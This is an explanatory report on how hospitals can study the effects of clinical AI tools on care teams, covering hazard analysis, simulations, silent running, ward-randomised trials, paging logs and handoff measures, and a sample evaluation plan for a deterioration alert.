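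In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals keep monitoring a tool's quality after they introduce it, and report safety events confidentially so that others can learn from them. It also recommends that they use their existing incident-tracking systems where possible and consider updating the kinds of incident they track.

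AHRQ advises hospitals to add AI categories to their incident forms, define what counts as an AI-related safety event, give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs, and compare a tool's performance in use with the vendor's figures. It discusses effects on staff mainly under training, where it recommends that clinicians learn when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene. This advice is sensible, but it focuses on how individual clinicians use a tool, so a hospital could follow all of it and still not notice if its nurses had stopped asking each other questions at handoff.

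The FDA deals mostly with manufacturers. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on the data and documentation they should provide for AI devices (Healthcare Brew, 2025). Later that year it asked for public comment on how to measure the devices' performance in real use and on how clinicians interact with them. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report every three months on changes to a device's training data or conditions of use. Manufacturers are well placed to do that, but they cannot tell whether junior doctors on a ward have stopped speaking up.

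Some researchers want hospitals to monitor AI the way regulators monitor drugs after approval, a practice that *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* calls algorithmovigilance. The comparison is useful because rare side effects often appear only after thousands of people have taken a drug. But a drug's side effects nearly always appear in the person who took it, whereas a clinical AI tool may cause problems for a colleague of the user who has never opened it. A reporting system modelled on drug safety would need to accept complaints from people such as a physiotherapist who is no longer told the treatment plan because the doctor assumes she has read the AI's note.

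IMPACC, a monitoring platform described in the National Academies slides, comes closer than the official guidance to covering communication between colleagues. It tracks how much clinicians use a tool, its effects on workflow, automation bias, deskilling, and the experience of staff and patients. Communication isn't one of its headings, but a hospital could include it under workflow.

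## How such effects can be studied

Most effects on care teams can be detected only by comparison with a baseline, so research has to begin before the tool is introduced. Few tools are studied that carefully. Researchers at the University of Toronto could link only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). Even a good trial may not measure how a device affects the user's colleagues.

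The main methods suit different stages. The times below are rough estimates for one tool in one hospital.

| Stage | Method | Can detect | Misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Hazard analysis | Failures that somebody can imagine | How often they happen | A few meetings over one or two months |
| Before use | Team simulation | Whether people challenge a wrong tool | Habits that take months to form | Two to six months |
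| Before use | Silent running | Accuracy and number of alerts on local patients | Any change in behaviour | Three to six months |
| Rollout | Cluster trial | Effects compared with wards that lack the tool | Rare harms, unless it is huge | One to two years |
| Rollout | Stepped-wedge trial | The same, while every ward gets the tool | Effects that develop slowly | One to two years |
| After | Interrupted time series | Changes in anything the hospital already counts | Which of several changes was the cause | Weeks, if the monthly figures exist |
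| After | Message and access logs | Who contacted whom, and who opened what | Conversation | One to several months |
| After | Field observation | Things nobody thought to count | Rare events | Tens to hundreds of hours |
| After | Repeated surveys | What staff feel and say they do | What staff don't notice | About ten minutes a person each time |

### Imagining failures in advance

Radiotherapy departments have a lot of practice at predicting failures, usually through failure mode and effects analysis. People from several professions first map each step of the work. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes how they then try to predict the ways each step could fail, and score each failure for likelihood, severity and how easily someone would detect it. Teams commonly multiply the three scores and deal with the highest-scoring failures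 first.

An analysis of AI-written summaries for nursing handoffs might include these rows. The scores are invented and run from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), so a 10 for detection means nobody would notice.

| Step | Possible failure | Likelihood | Severity | Detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software drafts the summary | It leaves out a stopped drug | 4 | 8 | 7 | 224 |
| Day nurse reviews it | She signs without reading | 6 | 6 | 8 | 288 |
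| Night nurse takes over | She reads it instead of asking questions | 5 | 8 | 10 | 400 |

The last row has the highest total, but a real list could easily omit it. A map drawn from the hospital's written procedure would probably include "read the summary" but not "ask whether the patient has been out of bed". The group needs a nurse who does handoffs, and should watch a few handoffs before drawing the map. The scores are only educated guesses, and multiplying them can mislead. A rare, fatal failure (2 for likelihood, 10 for severity) gets the same total as a constant nuisance (10 and 2).

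The group will have little published evidence to support its scores for text tools. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a scoping review, found that only six of the studies it covered (20%) had analysed failures. The method is also time-consuming and depends heavily on experts' experience, according to *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models could suggest failures to add to an expert team's list. That might save time on common failures, but a language model has no information about how a particular ward hands over its patients.

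Systems-theoretic process analysis works backwards from the harm. Leveson developed it in the late 2000s, according to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*. The group doing the analysis first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who directs whom and what feedback each person or system gets. For each action, the group asks what would happen if it were not taken, taken wrongly or taken at the wrong time, and then looks for possible causes.

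On a ward with a deterioration alert, a nurse might fail to call the rapid response team because no alert has appeared, because she thinks the software has already alerted the team, or because the doctor has seen the score and seemed unworried. The method is good at finding failures of this kind, in which the equipment works as designed but the patient still gets no help.

The results of a hazard analysis depend on who is included in the diagram of the system. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) has a diagram with a clinician, a diagnostic program and a patient. Its five hazards include excessive reliance on the program, excessive distrust of it and a breakdown in communication between the clinician and the program. To study effects on a care team, a hospital would have to add the nurse, the pharmacist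 and the night doctor, which the method allows. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of a form of radiotherapy, even lists mental distress to staff as a hazard.

### Rehearsing with a tool that is wrong

Researchers can use simulation to test whether a team notices its AI tool's mistakes without putting patients at risk. The experiments with deliberately wrong advice mostly tested doctors one at a time, so they can't show whether a colleague would have caught the error.

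In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) filmed 45 teams of four doctors and nurses from a Swiss intensive care unit treating a mannequin with a life-threatening condition. The teams used a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient, which the researchers counted as an AI team member. A trained coder marked each time somebody voiced a doubt or contradicted a colleague. This happened 5.7 times per 20 minutes in the teams that treated the patient better and 4.7 times in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

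The teams differed more clearly in the order of events. In the better teams, people who had just taken information from the ventilator were more likely than expected to suggest a new diagnosis or voice a doubt next. The weaker teams didn't show this pattern. Perhaps the ventilator gave people something neutral to cite when they disagreed, or perhaps better teams make better use of any information. The study can't show which explanation is right, because every team had the ventilator and the researchers didn't plant errors in it.

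A study with planted errors could use the invented patient with pneumonia and a swollen calf. The researchers would tell only the junior doctor about the calf, and program the tool to give fluid on the lungs as the diagnosis. Half the teams, chosen at random, would see this answer before they discussed the patient, and the rest only after everyone had given an opinion. The researchers would count how many teams in each group heard about the calf.

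A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group as 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, using values from the normal distribution.) If two thirds of the teams that talked first mentioned the calf, and one third of those that saw the answer first did, *p* would be 1/2 and *d* would be 1/3. The study would need 36 teams in each group, or 288 people in total with four to a team.

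The study needed a lot of staff, but the Swiss researchers ran it during the unit's yearly training, when the staff would have been in the simulator anyway. Coding took more effort, and the training for it alone lasted over eight hours.

Simulations mainly show what people do when they know they are being watched. They can't reproduce how someone behaves after six months with a tool that has nearly always been right. The short-term effects may still be considerable. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* cites research in which people working with AI fell back on brief exchanges about the task instead of the fuller discussion found in good human teams.

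### Running the tool where nobody can see it

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a tool processes real patients' data but its output doesn't enter the record or influence decisions. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, this lets the hospital see how the tool performs with its own mix of patients and way of working, which the training data may not reflect. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, also argue for evaluating AI locally.

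A few months can be enough to estimate the share of deteriorating patients that a model flags. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, patients deteriorated in 4.6% of hospital stays. If 20 wards with the same rate each admit 500 patients a year, about 115 patients will deteriorate in three months, enough to estimate the share to within about nine percentage points.

Silent running can also show how much new information alerts would give staff. Suppose 40 of 100 correct silent alerts come after the nurse has phoned the doctor. A test of accuracy would count those 40 as successes, but on a live ward they would only be interruptions. To identify such alerts, the hospital has to compare the time of each alert with its records of pages and calls.

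Running a model without showing staff its alerts can't show whether they will trust, resent or ignore them. But because the alerts haven't yet changed the ward's habits, this is the right time to record how often nurses call doctors and how long handoffs last. It is also much cheaper than a randomised trial, which *AI as an intervention* describes as expensive, so a hospital can use it to reject a poor model before paying for a trial.

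### Why trials randomise wards

The simplest trial of an alert would switch it on for half the patients on each ward. But a nurse may have three patients with the alert and two without. If she learns from the alert to take a rising breathing rate seriously, she'll do so for all five.

A trial underestimates an alert's benefit if some of that benefit spreads to patients without the alert. Suppose the alert cuts emergencies from 10% of patients to 8%, and half the benefit spreads to the patients without it, whose rate falls to 9%. The researchers have to detect a difference of one percentage point instead of two, which takes nearly four times as many patients.

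The error can also go the other way. If the nurse gets used to being warned, she may watch her two other patients, who are controls, less closely and miss something. They do worse because of the alert, but their worse outcomes make it look better in the results. A study of care teams should detect this kind of harm, but randomising patients makes it count as evidence for the tool.

Researchers randomise whole wards, in what they call a cluster trial, to limit mixing between staff who use the AI tool and staff who don't. A 74-unit trial did this to test an alert that uses nurses' notes to warn of patient deterioration. Some mixing remains, because junior doctors cover several wards and agency nurses move between them. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid most of it, but few research teams can recruit enough hospitals.

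Randomising wards also requires many more patients, because patients on the same ward share staff and often a type of illness, so they tend to have similar outcomes. The intra-ward correlation measures this similarity as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. Suppose 3% of patients die on wards without an alert, researchers want to detect a fall to 2.5%, and the intra-ward correlation is 0.005.

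| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per arm, if they were independent | 16 × 0.0275 × 0.9725 ÷ 0.005² | About 17,100 |
| Design effect, with 500 patients per ward | 1 + 499 × 0.005 | About 3.5 |
| Patients per arm, randomising by ward | 17,100 × 3.5 | About 60,000 |
| Wards per arm | 60,000 ÷ 500 | 120 |

Running the trial for longer reduces the number of wards needed, but only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.005, a ward can never provide more information than 200 independent patients (1 ÷ 0.005), however many it admits. The trial would need at least 86 wards in each arm even if it ran for decades. Measuring each ward before the alert arrives can reduce that number, because researchers can then compare each ward with its own earlier results.

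Rare harms are even harder to detect. If an alert caused one extra death per 1,000 patients, raising the death rate from 3% to 3.1%, a trial would need about 470,000 patients per arm to detect the increase, before accounting for similarities between patients on the same ward. No hospital will run a trial that large, and a trial on a few dozen wards has to focus on outcomes that can be measured often, such as how soon a doctor sees a deteriorating patient.

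In a stepped-wedge trial, the design that Wisconsin used for its scribe, 20 wards could get the alert in four randomly ordered groups of five, one group every two months. It is easier to get staff to agree to this design because every ward eventually gets the alert, and the hospital has time to train people. But more wards have the alert as the months pass, so researchers have to separate its effect from anything else that changed, such as the season. No ward is left for comparison once the last group starts, after six months, so the trial would miss a decline in nurses' vigilance that takes a year to develop.

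The tool may change during the trial. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that AI scribes in live use go through repeated product changes. Results from the first and last months may therefore come from different versions of the software. Researchers should at least record which version was in use on each date.

### Following the figures after launch

Many hospitals install a tool everywhere at once and only later study its effects. An interrupted time series can then be the best method available. Researchers fit a trend to monthly figures from before the launch and check whether later figures depart from it.

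The trend matters because comparing simple averages before and after a launch can suggest an effect that does not exist. Suppose nurses' calls to the rapid response team were already falling by 0.1 a month, from 9.1 to 8.0 per 1,000 patient-days over the year before an alert was introduced. If that decline continues, the yearly average will fall from 8.55 to 7.35. A manager comparing the two averages would report a 14% drop in calls since the launch, although the alert had changed nothing.

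Monthly data for about a year before and after a tool's introduction make it possible to account for seasonal changes and the confusion of the first weeks. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from that of anything else that changed in the same month, which was a problem in both Pittsburgh and New Jersey. It helps to add a similar hospital without the tool and to track an outcome the tool shouldn't affect. If patient falls drop as sharply as cardiac arrests after a hospital introduces a cardiac arrest alert, something broader than the alert is probably the cause. A hospital whose alert has a fixed threshold can also compare patients just above and below it, as Stanford did.

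### What 1.5 million pages can show

Text messages between staff leave a record, so researchers can count them. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,519,445 pages that Vanderbilt staff sent about patients on ordinary wards between January 2018 and June 2021. In 5,114 of the 111,346 hospital stays, the patient had a rapid response call, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

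| Period before the deterioration | Events with no page about the patient |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2,749 (53.8%) |
| 12 hours | 1,446 (28.3%) |
| 24 hours | 645 (12.6%) |

Staff may have been worried about some of the one in eight patients for whom no earlier page was found, since a nurse who phoned the doctor or spoke to him in the corridor left no page. Other patients collapse without warning. The researchers also couldn't match 22.5% of the pages to a hospital stay. The unmatched pages they read were about matters such as scheduling and beds, but a few urgent pages may have been missed because they were filed under the wrong name.

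The 12.6% is more useful as a baseline. A hospital could calculate the same figure every month and investigate if it rose after an alert was introduced, since a rise might mean that nurses were waiting for the software. Vanderbilt adopted the Epic Deterioration Index in July 2020, a year before the data end, so its log could in principle be used to look for such a rise. Arvelo and colleagues didn't compare paging before and after the adoption, and the pandemic would have made the comparison hard to interpret.

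Raw counts of messages can mislead when patients stay for different lengths of time. Staff sent an average of 21.5 pages about each patient who deteriorated and 13.3 about each of the others. But the patients who deteriorated stayed 16.5 days on average, compared with 5.1 for the others, so staff sent about half as many pages per day about them. Every admission and discharge probably generates some pages however long the stay, which inflates the daily rate for short stays.

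The pages also contain information that the vital signs lack. A model that used only pages predicted deterioration within 12 hours less well than the Epic index, scoring 0.724 against 0.773, where 0.5 is guessing. Combining the two raised the score to 0.797. If an alert led nurses to page less, some of that information would be lost. The test covered one hospital and the combined model still missed most events, so these results don't yet justify using it on a ward.

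Record systems also log who opened which document and when. These logs could show that half the night nurses never open the AI summary, or that nurses' handoffs get shorter after they open it. They can't show whether the nurses read it. Although the data already exist, interpreting them takes work. At Vanderbilt, a clinician confirmed all 5,114 deteriorations by reading the patients' charts, which would take about 850 hours at ten minutes each.

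### Watching people work

Computer timestamps can also mismeasure time, because a record system may count a doctor as writing for as long as the note is open, even if she's talking to the patient. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), five trained observers instead sat in consulting rooms at Singapore General Hospital and timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians, 78 with the hospital's own scribe and 91 without.

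| | Without the scribe | With the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation per consultation | 5.3 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Share of the consultation spent looking at the patient | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Total time per patient | 13.7 minutes | 13.2 minutes |

The difference in total time could easily be due to chance, so the clinicians seem to have spent the saved minute on their patients. Timestamps would not have recorded where they were looking.

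Whether the saving in documentation time was statistically significant depended on the analysis. It was not significant (*P* = 0.07) when the researchers treated all 169 consultations as unrelated, but it was (*P* = 0.04) when they accounted for each clinician having worked both ways. Some clinicians always write longer notes, and comparing clinicians with themselves removes that difference. In a trial where each ward has only one version, similarities within a ward make the result less precise. A result this close to the significance threshold is weak evidence of a time saving under either analysis.

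The study's design also favored the scribe. All nine clinicians were experienced users who chose which clinics the observers would attend, and the observers knew when the scribe was on. The observers timed about 38 hours of work, which a hospital could manage, but they recorded only the clinician and the patient. A similar study of a care team would also need someone to follow the nurse.

Less structured methods can find effects that nobody planned to measure. The account of nurses' tactful phone calls at Duke came from interviews. *Exploring Practices During Nursing Handovers in Critical Care*, an anthropological study of an intensive care unit, found that handovers let experienced nurses show their expertise, teach junior colleagues and influence decisions, which reversed the usual balance of power. A hospital that only timed its handovers might shorten them without noticing that nurses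 had lost some of these opportunities.

Field studies are slow and depend on who grants the researcher access. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* is a study of one cardiac and chest intensive care unit, with 14 participants. The researchers couldn't film or record on the unit, and its leaders helped identify interviewees, so critics of those leaders may have been harder to find.

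Repeated surveys reach more people. They should ask the same staff the same questions before and after the launch, and report each ward separately. If only the enthusiasts answer the second time, attitudes will seem to have improved. An anonymous code that links each person's answers solves most of this problem. Questions about recent behaviour, such as "In your last five shifts, did you keep a concern to yourself because the tool disagreed?", are more informative than general ones, such as "Do you trust the tool?"

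### Measuring a handoff

Researchers can count what people say in a handover. *Handover patterns* (Ilan, LeBaron and colleagues, 2012) analysed 40 filmed handovers by senior doctors in a Canadian intensive care unit, which gives a baseline from before AI summaries existed.

| Measure | What to count | Starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | Questions from the person taking over, per patient | 3.9 |
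| Minutes spoken | Length of the conversation, per patient | 2 minutes 58 seconds |
| Disagreements voiced | Each doubt about, or contradiction of, a colleague or the tool | None for handoffs; about 5 per 20 minutes in the Swiss simulated emergencies |
| New facts | Anything said that isn't in the record or the summary | None |

The number of questions varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 3.3. For averages, the rule of thumb becomes 16 times the square of the standard deviation, divided by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall of one question per patient would take about 175 handovers before the tool and 175 after, or roughly nine hours of recording each time. This estimate is optimistic, because the same few people do many of the handovers and each has their own style. Even so, a hospital can find out fairly quickly whether its staff are asking fewer questions, whereas detecting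 a change in deaths takes tens of thousands of patients.

Fewer questions may be an improvement, since nobody needs to ask for the potassium level if the summary already gives it. Coders should therefore separate questions that the record could answer from those that bring out new information, such as whether the patient has been out of bed, because a fall in the second kind is the worrying one.

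It also matters when in a handover people ask questions. Harms, Stukker and colleagues (2025), in *Medical handovers*, analysed 12 simulated intensive care handovers between junior doctors in the Netherlands. In some parts, the doctor taking over said little more than "yes" or "okay", while in others they asked questions. A tool that replaced the parts with questions would do more damage than one that shortened the other parts, even if both saved the same amount of time. After each handover, the two doctors separately answered questions about the patient, which showed whether they had the same understanding. A hospital could use the same test to catch handovers that sounded good but left the doctors with different understandings.

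Coders need clear definitions. Two coders in the Canadian study counted the same average number of questions but often disagreed about which part of a standard handover format a sentence belonged to. Software may eventually do much of the counting. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams* (Hsu, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TeamVision that captured speech and movement in 56 teams of nursing students during simulations. The students rated it useful and trustworthy, but the paper warns that staff may see such tools as surveillance. Nurses who feel watched may ask questions only because they are being recorded, so researchers should promise that managers won't see individual recordings, and should delete the recordings after coding.

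### A plan for one alert on 20 wards

Suppose a hospital wants to introduce a deterioration alert that messages a patient's nurse and doctor. It has 20 wards, each admitting about 500 patients a year. A one-year trial with ten wards in each arm could detect a fall in deaths only if the rate dropped by about half, from 3% to roughly 1.5%. The hospital therefore shouldn't promise to find out whether the alert saves lives, but it can find out whether doctors reach deteriorating patients sooner and whether the alert makes anything else on the ward worse.

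Six months before the launch, a small group including ward nurses and a junior doctor does the hazard analysis. The alert starts running silently on all 20 wards, and the hospital takes its baseline measurements. It then picks ten wards at random to go live. The other ten keep the silent version for 18 months, so researchers can compare patients who crossed the alert threshold on both sets of wards. The silent wards also let researchers judge the model on patients whose care it has not changed.

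The main measure is the time between a patient crossing the threshold and a doctor seeing them. At the Stanford wards' rate, roughly 90 patients a month would cross it across ten wards. A faster visit may not benefit the patient, so the group names its balancing measures before the launch.

| Balancing measure | Harm it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Rapid response calls that nurses make without an alert | Nurses wait for the software |
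| Patients who deteriorate with no alert, and no page or call in the previous 12 hours | Staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance |
| Transfers to intensive care | False alarms fill the beds |
| Late drug doses for other patients | Staff answer alerts at their neighbours' expense |
| Questions at handoff that bring out something new | The score replaces the conversation |

Observers work on four wards, two with live alerts and two without. In each round, they record about 90 patient handovers per ward. At three minutes a patient, that takes about four and a half hours per ward, so four rounds on all four wards, including the baseline, take about 70 hours. With only two wards of each kind, the group can use the results as a guide, but they don't prove anything about the other 16 wards.

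All 20 wards keep a log of surprises, good and bad. Anyone can add to it, including clerks and physiotherapists, and a researcher phones each ward once a week to ask for more. The wards without live alerts need the log as much as the others, because odd things happen on every ward and staff with a new alert will tend to blame it for them. If the same entry turns up on three live wards, the group adds a measure for it to the next round. The log also records every software update.

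The group repeats all the measurements at 1, 6 and 18 months. The first round is meant to catch faults and confusion, such as messages that go to a doctor who has gone home. It's too early for rare events. At Vanderbilt's rate, ten wards would have about ten rapid response calls in a month, and a drop to seven would not be evidence of an effect. By six months, staff have settled into habits. By 18 months, some of the nurses and most of the junior doctors will never have worked on the ward without the alert, so this round is the best chance to see whether they still call for help unprompted. If the hospital won't keep ten wards waiting that long, it can turn on the alert there after the six-month round, but the last round will then have no comparison wards.

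Before the launch, the hospital writes the rule for stopping the alert and gives the decision to a nurse, a doctor and a statistician who had no part in buying it. If the alert contributes to a death or serious injury, they pause it within a day and keep it off until they understand why. They also pause it at six months if patients who deteriorate without an alert are over 15 percentage points more likely than those on the comparison wards to have had no page or call in the previous 12 hours.

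That limit is a compromise, because a lower one would catch more real harm but also stop more harmless alerts. In six months, about 115 patients would deteriorate in each set of wards, and a model that misses half of them would leave about 58 per set to compare. If the true rate were 28% in both sets, as in the Vanderbilt pages, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the limit about 4% of the time. If the alert raised the rate by 15 points, the rule would detect it only about half the time.

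The last part of the rule covers an alert that is harmless but doesn't help. If, after 18 months, doctors aren't reaching flagged patients sooner, the hospital switches the alert off. In every other case, the hospital pauses the alert by returning it to silent mode, so that scores keep accumulating while the group works out what went wrong.
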